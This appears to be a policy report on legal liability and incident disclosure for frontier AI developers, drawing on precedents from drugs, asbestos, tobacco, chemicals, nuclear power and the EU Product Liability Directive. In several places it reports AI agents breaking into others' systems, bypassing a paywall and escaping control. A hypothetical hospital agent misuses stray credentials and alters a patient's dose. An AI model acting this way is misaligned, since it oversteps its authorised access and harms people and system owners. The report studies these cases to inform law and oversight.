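California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Plaintiffs can use it to "borrow" another law, arguing that a company competes unfairly by breaking it. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
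- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that can get out of their developers' control.

The plaintiffs also argue that this conduct is a public nuisance, which in California includes anything that endangers the health of a considerable number of people or obstructs their free use of property. That would explain why they accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of computer systems.

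Private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from planned work to respond to the dangers of AI. California's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this part of the case may be stronger than it looks, provided the nonprofits spent the resources on something other than preparing the lawsuit.

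#### The companies' own words

The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which the firm Platkin LLP filed for the plaintiffs, relies heavily on statements by the companies and their leaders.

| Statement the plaintiffs quote | How useful it is as evidence |
|---|---|
| Altman, 2015: AI will probably "lead to the end of the world" | Weak against OpenAI, which did not exist yet |
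| Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, 2014: developing AI is like "summoning the demon" | Weak, because SpaceX was not developing such models at the time |
| Amodei, 2025: a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" | Shows awareness of serious risk, but it is a personal estimate about AI in general |
| Google DeepMind paper, 2025: severe harms could "permanently destroy humanity" | Considered work by the company's researchers, but about what could happen |
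| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive: there are safety concerns about misuse and keeping control of superintelligence | Shows awareness, though the wording is mild |
| Anthropic's amended share filing, November 2026: insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophe | A formal company statement, but about the size of a loss and not its likelihood |

In an injury case, a plaintiff often needs a warning only to show what the company knew. These plaintiffs want a judge to act on the danger itself, so they need the warnings to be accurate, and they say they are: "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." The rule on a party's own statements lets a court consider a warning as evidence of the danger, but it doesn't make a chief executive's guess more reliable. A judge could accept that Amodei honestly believes in a 25% risk and still ask how anyone could calculate it.

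The plaintiffs' list of incidents is probably better evidence for an injunction, because a court can treat past conduct as a sign of what will happen next. Besides the Hugging Face, Medicare and Philadelphia cases, they cite an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and an agent that got past a paywall to reach vote-count data from the state of Georgia. These are allegations, though the companies have admitted some of the events. The incidents also support a narrower remedy than the plaintiffs want, since a judge could order better isolation for hacking tests without stopping all new models.

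#### The defendants' answer and the current stage

Bot Mutiny reported that the companies had not filed an answer by 13 November and that no court had ruled. Meta declined to comment. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so the companies' answers would not usually be due before mid-December.

The companies will probably argue that the legislature has already dealt with the subject. SB 53 regulates frontier developers without prohibiting them from building models, and under California case law, plaintiffs can't use the Unfair Competition Law to attack conduct that the legislature has expressly permitted. The plaintiffs can reply that regulating an activity, or failing to ban it, doesn't permit every way of carrying it out. The companies may also say that elected officials should decide whether to halt an industry, and that nobody could define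 a "new model" precisely enough for a court order.

Because the plaintiffs want an injunction rather than damages, a judge would probably decide the case without a jury. Rule 403 and its California equivalent would then matter less, since judges generally trust themselves not to be prejudiced by a frightening quotation.

Some government plaintiffs want similar restrictions. In September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, according to Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026). Eight states filed cases against OpenAI in October and are seeking limits on self-improving models in some of them, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

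Another group of plaintiffs objects to the companies slowing down. AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google under competition law for publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The public statements are at least part of the alleged offence, so the hearsay rule would not be much of an obstacle. The two suits put company lawyers in an awkward position, because a public statement that AI is moving too fast could help one set of plaintiffs and a joint promise to slow down could help the other.

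### Is frontier AI an abnormally dangerous activity?

Plaintiffs could also use developers' warnings to argue for strict liability, which in US law makes people who carry out certain activities, such as blasting with explosives, pay for the harm they cause even if they took every reasonable precaution. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, requires that the activity create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that it not be in common usage. California courts weigh a longer list of factors from an earlier edition, including how likely and severe the harm is and whether the activity's value to the community outweighs its dangers.

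The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has argued that courts should treat the training and deployment of some advanced AI systems this way. Developers' own statements support parts of his argument. Their predictions of catastrophe help show that the possible harm is severe, but their statements about the limits of safeguards may be more useful, because they concern the risk that remains despite reasonable care. Anthropic, for example, has said that probably no developer can prevent every jailbreak and that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques. A plaintiff could use these admissions to argue that even a careful company can't make the activity safe.

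One objection to strict liability is that many of the known failures look preventable, such as OpenAI's quick restart of its tests in July and the configuration error behind Anthropic's break-ins. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to a chemical spill from a railway car, largely because ordinary care could have prevented such spills and negligence law was enough to encourage that care. Developers could make the same argument about sandboxes and configuration errors.

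Developers could also argue that AI is in common usage, since more than a billion people use it. Plaintiffs would answer that only a few companies train frontier models. But the *Restatement* treats transmitting electricity as common even though few companies do it, because power lines are everywhere. Running a chatbot seems more like transmitting electricity than training a model in a data centre does, so the answer may depend on which activity caused the harm.

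The doctrine also covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. If a court applied it to frontier AI because an agent might escape and attack a hospital, the doctrine would help victims of such an attack, but probably not the family of someone who died by suicide after talking to a chatbot. Ordinary product liability fits the family's claim better.

The objection that this would punish companies for honesty is weaker here than in a case about one company's knowledge, because a court would be classifying the whole activity. A developer that had never warned anyone would face the same strict liability as Anthropic for the same work. No US court has yet held that developing frontier AI is abnormally dangerous.

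### Describing a risk that has already happened

Securities law can penalise a company for a warning that is too mild. In the federal courts that cover California, a company may mislead investors by saying something "could" happen when it knows it already has.

In 2018 Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed, although it already knew that a flaw in its Google+ social network had exposed users' private data. A federal appeals court let shareholders sue over this in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. In 2023 the same court took a similar view of Facebook's warnings about the misuse of users' data. The US Supreme Court agreed to review that decision but dismissed the case in November 2024 without deciding it. Other federal courts have been less strict, and one held in 2015 that investors do not read risk factors as a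 description of what has already happened.

Suppose the maker of the hospital agent sold shares after the overdose and told investors only that its agents "may" one day use credentials without permission. Buyers could argue that the warning was misleading, because the agent had already done so and a patient had been hurt. They would have to show that a reasonable investor would have found the omission important. They would not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, because federal law holds a company liable for materially misleading statements in a share offering's registration document even if it made them innocently.

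Anthropic had already disclosed four break-ins by its models when it filed to go public in October. The rule gives a company in that position a strong reason to describe such events to investors as facts, not just possibilities, even where no incident law requires a report. It applies only to events that matter to investors, so a near miss that caused no losses might never appear in a filing. The patient could sue under this rule only if they had bought shares, but their lawyers could quote the filing as evidence of what the company knew.

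## How do liability rules for other products affect what companies disclose?

Lawsuits against AI developers are too recent to show how liability changes what companies disclose, but makers of drugs, asbestos, cigarettes and chemicals have faced liability suits for decades. Some strengthened their warnings as they learned more, while others hid what they knew for 20 years or longer. Their choices depended largely on whether a company's knowledge affected its liability and whether anyone could obtain its files.

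### The duty to warn

In failure-to-warn cases, courts generally ask what the company should have known as well as what it did know. Otherwise, a company could escape liability by never testing its product.

The duty to warn can continue after the sale. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* requires a seller to warn existing customers when a reasonable seller would do so, which depends on four conditions:

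- the seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm
- it can identify the people who need a warning, and they probably don't know about the risk
- it can reach them, and they can act on the warning
- the risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning them.

Suppose the maker of the invented hospital agent discovered only after selling it that the agent used stray passwords. The company would know which hospitals used the agent and could give them a simple instruction, so it would probably have to warn them. A developer that had published a model's weights might have no such duty to people running copies, because it wouldn't know who they were.

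Some states do not recognise a duty to warn after sale. Where the duty exists, it usually doesn't include repairing the product, so a developer could meet it by telling hospitals about the flaw without fixing it.

### Prescription drugs and *Wyeth v. Levine*

Drug companies have an especially clear duty to keep their warnings up to date. In April 2000 Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a Vermont clinic with a migraine. A physician assistant injected Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug made by Wyeth, directly into a vein. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated Levine's forearm. Giving the drug through a drip would have almost eliminated this risk. The label warned about gangrene but not specifically about the danger of direct injection. A jury awarded Levine $7.4 million.

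In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the drug manufacturer Wyeth argued that the FDA had approved its label, so a state court could not find it inadequate. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Levine. The majority held that a manufacturer is responsible for its label for as long as the drug is on the market. An FDA regulation also allowed Wyeth to strengthen the warning before the agency approved the change. Levine had presented evidence of at least 20 earlier amputations. Wyeth had told the FDA about the first, in 1967, but it could have analysed the later cases and added a stronger warning.

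The majority also argued that lawsuits "uncover unknown drug hazards" and encourage companies to disclose risks promptly. The FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, and manufacturers knew more about them than the agency did. This was a judgment about incentives, and the court cited no measurement of how much companies disclosed. Justice Stephen Breyer, who joined the majority, added that lawsuits could sometimes interfere with the FDA's efforts to specify exactly which cautions belong on a label.

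Two later Supreme Court decisions show how much the incentive depends on the details of the law. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the court barred similar claims against makers of generic drugs, because federal law does not let them change their labels on their own. In *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), it held that a drug company can use the FDA's refusal of a stronger warning as a defence only if it shows that it had fully informed the agency of the reasons for that warning.

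Fear of lawsuits may also encourage companies to warn about every possible risk. Duke, Friedlin and Ryan (2011), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Adverse Events and "Overwarning" in Drug Labeling*, found that 5,602 US drug labels listed an average of about 70 side effects each. A doctor could easily miss an important one in a list that long. System cards could become similarly overloaded if developers found that adding paragraphs reduced their liability.

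A continuing duty to warn would fill a gap in California's AI law, which does not require another transparency report when a developer discovers a new danger in an unchanged model. But drug companies mainly warn doctors, who can judge the risk for each patient, while a teenager using a chatbot at home has nobody in that role. Developers also change their models far more often than drug companies change a drug, so a model may be gone before 20 similar injuries reveal a pattern.

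### Asbestos

In 1935 Sumner Simpson, the president of the asbestos company Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to a lawyer at Johns-Manville, the largest US producer, that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". They were discussing whether a trade magazine should publish articles about asbestosis, a lung disease caused by inhaling the fibres.

Workers won their first major victory without this letter. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld an award against several manufacturers for failing to warn Clarence Borel, who had installed insulation for 33 years. The court held the manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said they had a duty to test their products. Doctors had published evidence of the danger decades earlier, so Borel's lawyers could prove what the companies should have known without finding out what their executives had said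 in private.

Lawyers in a New Jersey case obtained Simpson's letters through discovery in 1977. The letters showed executives discussing how to keep the danger quiet, and this evidence of more than carelessness helped later plaintiffs seek punitive damages. Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982. *Asbestos Litigation* (Carroll and colleagues, 2005), a report from the policy institute RAND, estimated that about 730,000 people had made claims by the end of 2002. It also estimated that companies and insurers had spent about $70 billion, of which claimants received roughly 42%.

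These costs came too late to influence the people who made the decision. Asbestos diseases often take 20 to 50 years to appear, so an executive in 1935 could expect to retire before the lawsuits began. Many harms from AI agents appear much sooner. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for a few days before staff noticed them, so the people who ran the tests were still there to answer for them. Harms that develop slowly, such as emotional dependence on chatbots, seem more similar to asbestos diseases in this respect.

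Under the standard in *Borel*, an AI developer could not plead ignorance of a danger that experts had already described. The standard would help less where only the developer could have found the danger, for example by testing an unreleased model. A large enough catastrophe could also bankrupt a developer, as asbestos claims bankrupted Johns-Manville, and damages beyond what a company can pay give it no further incentive to be careful.

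### Tobacco

For about 40 years, smokers sued cigarette companies and almost always lost. The companies argued that smokers knew the risks and had chosen to take them, and they could outspend any individual plaintiff.

Mandatory warning labels also helped cigarette companies. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court held that federal law barred claims that cigarette advertisements after 1969 should have carried stronger warnings, but not claims that the companies had lied or conspired to hide the truth. Plaintiffs therefore needed evidence of what the companies had known and concealed.

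Some of that evidence was in a 1963 memo by Addison Yeaman, the general counsel of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, who wrote that the company was in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug. In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The next month, about 4,000 pages of Brown & Williamson's files arrived anonymously at the office of Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. Merrell Williams, a paralegal, had copied them while working for the company's lawyers.

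The states could afford much longer lawsuits than individual smokers could. Almost every state sued in the 1990s, and the settlements cost the tobacco industry hundreds of billions of dollars, as Stan recounts. Minnesota's case, which began in 1994 and settled in 1998, forced the companies to hand over more than 30 million pages of documents. The judge also ordered the release of about 39,000 documents that the companies had tried to keep confidential as communications with their lawyers. The settlements required the companies to put their documents online. In 2006 a federal judge relied heavily on such documents in finding that the companies had defrauded the public for decades.

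AI developers already warn publicly about the dangers of AI in general, but plaintiffs still lack documents about particular products. Whistleblowers could again provide these faster than the courts. But developers may run sensitive research through lawyers, as tobacco companies did.

*Cipollone* also illustrates a risk of federal legislation. If Congress required a standard warning on every chatbot and barred states from demanding more, developers could lose their strongest legal reason to write better warnings.

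### DuPont and unreported chemical data

A regulator can punish a company for concealing a hazard without proving that the hazard hurt anyone. The EPA did this to DuPont under the federal law that requires chemical companies to report evidence of substantial risk. DuPont used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. The EPA alleged that the company had known since 1981 that PFOA could pass from a pregnant worker to her foetus, and had later found it in local drinking water, but had reported neither fact.

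In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a penalty of $10.25 million and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects, without admitting liability. The EPA called it the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained under an environmental law. The combined $16.5 million was less than 1% of DuPont's profit that year.

The EPA learned much of this from an injury suit. Robert Bilott, a lawyer for a farming family who blamed the plant for the deaths of their cattle, obtained internal documents through discovery and sent them to the agency in 2001. A reporting duty with its own penalty can therefore still depend on lawsuits to reveal what a company failed to report.

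| Product | Early internal document | How outsiders obtained it | Years hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | Simpson's letter, 1935 | Discovery, 1977 | 42 |
| Cigarettes | Yeaman's memo, 1963 | A paralegal's leak, 1994 | 31 |
| PFOA | Data on a worker's pregnancy, 1981 | Discovery, 2001 | 20 |

The size of the penalty also matters. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, which it had spun off, agreed to pay about $671 million to settle roughly 3,550 injury claims, about 40 times the $16.5 million EPA settlement. If reporting a danger might bring lawsuits on that scale, a penalty the size of the EPA settlement gives a company little reason to report. Reporting PFOA in 1981 might also have prevented many of the injuries, but managers worried about the next year's results may not count that benefit.

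This kind of duty would suit AI because it avoids the difficult question of whether a model caused a particular injury. But California's maximum penalty for failing to report an incident is $1 million, even smaller than DuPont's penalty. An AI regulator would also need its own way to obtain test results, or it might have to wait for an injured person's lawyer to find them.

### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

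In the nuclear industry, compensation after a major accident depends much less on what the operator knew. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because companies did not want to build reactors without protection from huge claims, and insurers would not cover the whole risk. The Supreme Court upheld the Act's limit on liability in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978).

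Each large nuclear plant now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country pays up to about $166 million for each of its reactors. With about 95 reactors, the money available is

$0.5 billion + (95 × $0.166 billion) ≈ $16.3 billion.

The industry's liability ends there, although Congress has promised to consider further compensation. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", operators give up most of their usual defences, including that they were not at fault. Victims must still prove that radiation injured them. The commission has never made such a declaration, even after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The insurance pools paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after that accident, but around 2,000 residents who blamed radiation for their illnesses got nothing because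 they could not prove the link.

After a declared occurrence, admitting to an earlier warning would add little to the compensation an operator owes, because victims would not need the admission to make their claims. Operators also have a reason to watch one another, because all of them pay for the worst accidents. After Three Mile Island, operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and circulates lessons. But a limit on liability weakens the incentive to prevent the largest accidents. Operators' duty to disclose hazards comes from the commission's reporting rules, not from the Act.

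A similar pool for AI would have very few members. If five developers each contributed $166 million, they would raise only $830 million. To match the nuclear pool, each would have to contribute more than $3 billion. The source of a reactor's radiation is also known, whereas investigators might never trace an AI agent that attacked a hospital through stolen accounts. Pooled insurance makes the most sense for a catastrophe clearly caused by a developer's model, and it would do little for a family whose claim depends on whether a chatbot contributed to one death.

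### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union is about to apply strict liability to AI. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Injured people will have to prove only that the product was defective and caused their injury.

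Only people can claim, not companies, and only for certain kinds of harm:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for work
- destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

Hugging Face could not have claimed for its break-in under the directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a person whose AI agent loses their money will not be able to either. The invented hospital's patient could claim for the overdose. A person harmed by a chatbot's advice may face another obstacle, because the directive does not treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column had given a reader harmful advice. A claimant would argue that a chatbot is software and that its replies are how the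 software behaves. No court has yet decided the question under the new rules.

#### What warnings and updates are worth

The directive treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A developer can't avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects", so a warning about stray passwords in a system card would not make the hospital agent safe. Companies therefore gain less from publishing long lists of warnings. Under the directive, a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should also remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

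Developers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the developer itself knew, so staying ignorant does not help a developer. One developer's published research could therefore weaken a competitor's defence.

Under these rules, a developer remains responsible for defects caused by its updates, or by a failure to supply necessary safety updates, for as long as it controls the product. But releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

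#### Evidence and presumptions

An injured person who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. The court can order the company to compile the material and present it in a way ordinary people can understand. If the company fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective, but the company can try to prove otherwise. In the hospital case, a developer that refused to hand over the agent's logs would have to prove that its product was not defective.

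The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if proving it is excessively difficult, often because the technology is complex, and the claimant shows that it is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works internally. These rules could have helped plaintiffs in many of the older cases, who had to prove a technical point with evidence that the company held.

These powers are narrower than American discovery. A court may order only what is necessary and proportionate, and it must consider trade secrets. A European claimant is therefore unlikely to obtain anything like the 30 million pages in the Minnesota tobacco case. The law firm Freshfields notes that the directive does not explain what kind of failure to disclose triggers the presumption, so a late or partial answer could lead to disputes. The German industry federation BDI wants courts to interpret the new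 rules restrictively and protect trade secrets more strongly, according to its entry in the German parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026).

The duty also covers only evidence that the company has, so a developer that never saved its agent's logs has none to disclose. A court can presume a defect if a product lacks logging that the law requires, but the EU has postponed its logging rules for high-risk AI systems until at least December 2027. Until then, a developer might be better off keeping no logs than having logs that damage its case.

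#### Which countries are ready?

EU countries have to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that three of the 27 had done so (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania). Twelve had draft laws, seven had taken only early steps, and five had made no publicly known progress.

Germany's parliament scheduled a vote on modernising product liability law for 8 October (Hausding 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the governing coalition confirmed that week that the law had passed (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The law will cover apps and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). As of 4 December, Austria's government had still not sent a product liability bill to parliament (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

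If a country misses the deadline for implementing an EU directive, victims generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. The country's courts can only interpret existing national law as closely to the directive as that law's wording allows.

National laws will also differ. Reed Smith reports that Finland will not allow the defence based on undiscoverable defects, while Germany will keep it for most products. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make it easier for claimants to obtain a presumption when a case is hard to prove. In many EU countries, a company's communications with its in-house lawyers are not privileged, so developers there could not rely on those lawyers to keep safety research secret.

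The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after 8 December. An older chatbot will normally stay under the previous rules, but a later update that substantially changes it may bring it under the new ones. Courts will probably take years to decide how large an update has to be.

### Does liability lead to more disclosure or less?

Economic theory suggests that what companies disclose depends on the liability rule. *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) models companies that choose how much to investigate their products. When the companies have to disclose what they find, consumers learn more of what the companies know, but the companies investigate less. Under strict liability, the companies have no reason to hide a danger, because they pay for the harm either way. That result assumes that victims can recover their losses, and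 many smokers and asbestos workers could not.

Most studies that test this question with real data concern medicine and financial markets. Gallagher and colleagues (2006) surveyed 2,637 doctors for *US and Canadian Physicians' Attitudes and Experiences Regarding Disclosing Errors to Patients*. Canadian doctors face fewer lawsuits than US doctors, but the two groups reported similar attitudes to telling patients about errors and similar experience of doing so. This suggests that the threat of a lawsuit isn't the main reason doctors stay quiet, although the survey relied on doctors' own accounts.

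Admitting errors may not lead to more lawsuits. From 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals began admitting errors and offering compensation. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) reports that new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters. The study had no comparison group, and claims may have been falling elsewhere in Michigan too. Chatbot developers also often can't make such offers because, unlike hospitals, they don't know whom they have hurt.

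Studies of financial disclosure disagree on whether companies disclose more or less when they are less likely to be sued. After some US states made it harder for shareholders to sue directors on a company's behalf, companies in those states disclosed more, according to *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018). *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (Houston, Lin and colleagues, 2019) found that companies issued fewer earnings forecasts when legal changes reduced the risk of investors suing them for fraud. One such change was a 1999 appeals court ruling that made these suits harder to bring in western states.

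The difference may come from what plaintiffs allege. In fraud suits, investors often accuse a company of hiding bad news, so disclosing the news early helps protect the company. A suit against directors can be about almost any decision, and a candid statement may give the plaintiffs more material. If the same is true of AI, developers would have more reason to speak openly when they are liable for concealing a known danger than when their own warnings are the easiest evidence to use against them.

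None of these studies measured warnings about dangerous products, and it would be hard to run a similar study on AI. Researchers would need to compare developers under different liability rules, but there are few frontier developers and most of them sell in the same places. The uneven start across EU countries gives researchers little to compare, because a developer will probably publish the same system card in Austria as in Germany.

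## Should incident reports be shielded from lawsuits?

Developers would have less reason to keep an incident secret if nobody could use their reports against them. Lawmakers have tried two kinds of protection in other industries. An evidentiary privilege stops people from demanding a document for a lawsuit or using it in one. A safe harbour reduces or removes penalties. Both may reveal dangers sooner, but they can also take evidence away from the people a company has hurt.

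### When does it pay to report?

Suppose an AI agent has harmed several people and only its developer knows. In this example, whose figures are all invented, the developer would owe the victims $10 million if they found out. The law requires the developer to report the incident and sets a $20 million fine for concealing it. If the developer says nothing, there is a 20% chance that someone else will discover the incident.

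Reporting costs the developer $10 million. Concealment costs nothing if it works and $30 million if it fails, or $6 million on average, so a company that cared only about money would keep quiet. If p is the chance of discovery, F the fine and D the compensation, such a company reports when

p × F > (1 − p) × D.

The left side is the expected penalty for concealment, here $4 million. The right side is the extra liability that the report creates, which is $8 million rather than $10 million because the company already faced a 20% chance of having to pay the victims.

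| Change | Chance of discovery | Fine | Expected penalty | Extra liability from reporting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | $20m | $4m | $8m | Conceal |
| A shield removes $5m of the extra liability | 20% | $20m | $4m | $3m | Report |
| A larger fine | 20% | $50m | $10m | $8m | Report |
| Better detection | 40% | $20m | $8m | $6m | Report |
| A fine at California's maximum | 20% | $1m | $0.2m | $8m | Conceal |

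Better detection encourages reporting because it raises both the chance of the fine and the chance that the victims would have found out anyway. With California's fine, a shield would have to cut the extra liability from reporting below $200,000 before reporting cost less than staying silent.

A report adds to the company's liability in two ways. In the example, $5 million comes from giving victims evidence, and $3 million comes from alerting victims who did not know they had a claim. The shield in the table removes only the $5 million, because it only bars victims from using the report in court. To remove the other $3 million, the government would have to keep the report secret from the victims.

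The model leaves a lot out. A near miss has no victim to compensate, so the main legal risk of reporting one is that a later victim could use the report to show what the company knew. Where the law doesn't require a report, the company faces no fine for withholding one, so the model predicts that it won't report. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed many incidents in 2026 that no law clearly required them to report, so reputation and staff opinion probably matter too.

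### What existing shields protect

US law already contains several shields, and they protect quite different things.

| Shield | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation's voluntary reports | Spares people a fine or licence suspension for an accidental violation if they report within ten days | Accidents, crimes, deliberate violations and private lawsuits |
| NTSB accident reports | Bars the board's report from suits for damages | The investigators' factual reports |
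| Device makers' reports to the FDA | Provides that a report is not necessarily an admission that the device caused harm | Use of the report in court |
| Hospitals' reports about devices | Bars the report from private lawsuits | Reports the hospital knew were false |
| Hospital safety data | Bars plaintiffs from demanding or using analyses made for a patient safety organisation, a body that studies medical errors | Medical records and documents kept for other purposes |
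| Cyber-threat information (2015 law) | Bars suits against a company for sharing technical signs of an attack in the prescribed way | Suits over the attack itself |
| Critical infrastructure operators' reports (2022 law) | Bars courts from admitting the report, or ordering its disclosure | Records the company did not create solely for the report |

Aviation's waiver also requires that the FAA not have found the person in violation during the previous five years, and the FAA can still record the new violation. The waiver applies only to the FAA's own penalties, so it does not protect airlines from passengers' lawsuits.

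Medical device rules protect hospitals more than manufacturers. That makes sense if the hospital is mainly a witness to a defect in someone else's product. An AI law could make the same distinction, giving strong protection to a hospital that reports an agent's odd behaviour and less to the agent's developer.

Privileges can also conflict with reporting duties. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), a Florida hospital argued that the federal privilege for safety data covered its incident reports. The state's supreme court ruled that the privilege did not cover reports that Florida law required. A hospital may therefore have better protection for an analysis it volunteers than for a report it must file. An AI law that made near-miss reports compulsory would need to specify whether they were privileged.

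### The report and the facts behind it

In most of these systems, a privilege for a report does not cover the events the report describes. Suppose the maker of the hypothetical hospital agent tells a regulator that the agent used a stray password and altered a dose. If the law protects only the report, the injured patient's lawyers can't show it to a jury, but they can still demand the agent's logs and the engineers' test results, and question the engineers under oath.

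The US Supreme Court ruled on the limits of such a shield in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003). Ignacio Guillen's wife had died in a crash at an intersection in Washington state. The county had already applied to a federal programme for money to make the intersection safer. States had worried that identifying dangerous roads for this programme would expose them to lawsuits, so Congress barred plaintiffs from using information that officials compiled or collected for it. The court upheld this privilege. Guillen could not obtain accident reports from the road officials who had collected them for the funding application, but the privilege did not cover the copies that the sheriff held for law enforcement.

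The 2022 law on critical infrastructure protects only documents that a company creates for the sole purpose of preparing or submitting its report. Without this limit, a company could send its most damaging files to a regulator and then claim that they were privileged.

That wording would be harder to apply to AI. If a developer reran its model on the task that went wrong solely for its report, the results might be privileged. A plaintiff could repeat the run only if the developer had saved the model and the environment it ran in. A privilege for AI reports should therefore require developers to preserve both and let the plaintiff's experts test them.

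### What protection do AI reports have now?

SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, but the reporting section reproduced by Counsel Stack does not make them privileged in a lawsuit. California's public records law also expressly preserves litigants' discovery rights.

The state might refuse to hand over its copy of an incident report, because California has a privilege for information that officials receive in confidence. A judge can override the privilege if the plaintiff's need outweighs the public interest in secrecy. Even if the privilege holds, the plaintiff can ask the developer for its copy. If the developer told the state why the incident qualified as a critical safety incident, that explanation would be the company's own statement about how serious the incident was.

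European developers have slightly more protection. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which resembles the rule for device makers. The AI Act's confidentiality article binds the authorities that receive reports, but it doesn't stop a court from ordering a developer to disclose evidence.

The federal government is moving towards safe harbours. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that on 12 November the White House's AI task force discussed how banks, energy firms and emergency services could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. A White House memo followed on 7 December. According to Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*, agencies have a year to encourage companies to volunteer information about cyber threats, including incidents they have no duty to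 disclose, and to propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can bring. Companies would still have to fix the flaws they reported.

The memo tells agencies to review their "existing policies and authorities" (quoted in Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). Like the task force's earlier advice on liability, this does not affect private and state lawsuits, which probably worry developers most. The memo is also about cybersecurity, so it may not help a developer whose agent sends the police a false tip.

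Congress could go further, but it has struggled even to keep the 2015 law on cyber-threat information in force. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* that in November, 35 industry groups asked for the law's renewal because the latest temporary extension was due to end in December. Stan writes that the protections lapsed in January, but seems to overlook that extension.

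Other officials want AI companies to face more lawsuits. The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way to keep AI safe, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would not be a "liability shield" for AI companies (Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). A Democratic bill, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). If the government relies on lawsuits in place of regulation, a shield that weakens them does more harm.

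### Do shields increase reporting?

People often say that legal risk discourages them from disclosing incidents. According to an opinion piece in CyberScoop, after the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel supplier, many companies worried that sharing details with federal agencies would bring regulatory trouble. Physicians expressed a similar concern about legal risk in a survey that Wei and Heim cite. There is less evidence on how legal risk affects what people actually disclose.

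In 2001 Denmark began requiring air traffic controllers to report incidents, while promising them confidentiality and, with some exceptions, freedom from punishment for what they reported. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), from the Global Aviation Information Network, controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. The increase can't be attributed to these protections alone, because controllers now also faced a penalty for not reporting. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose much less, from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50.

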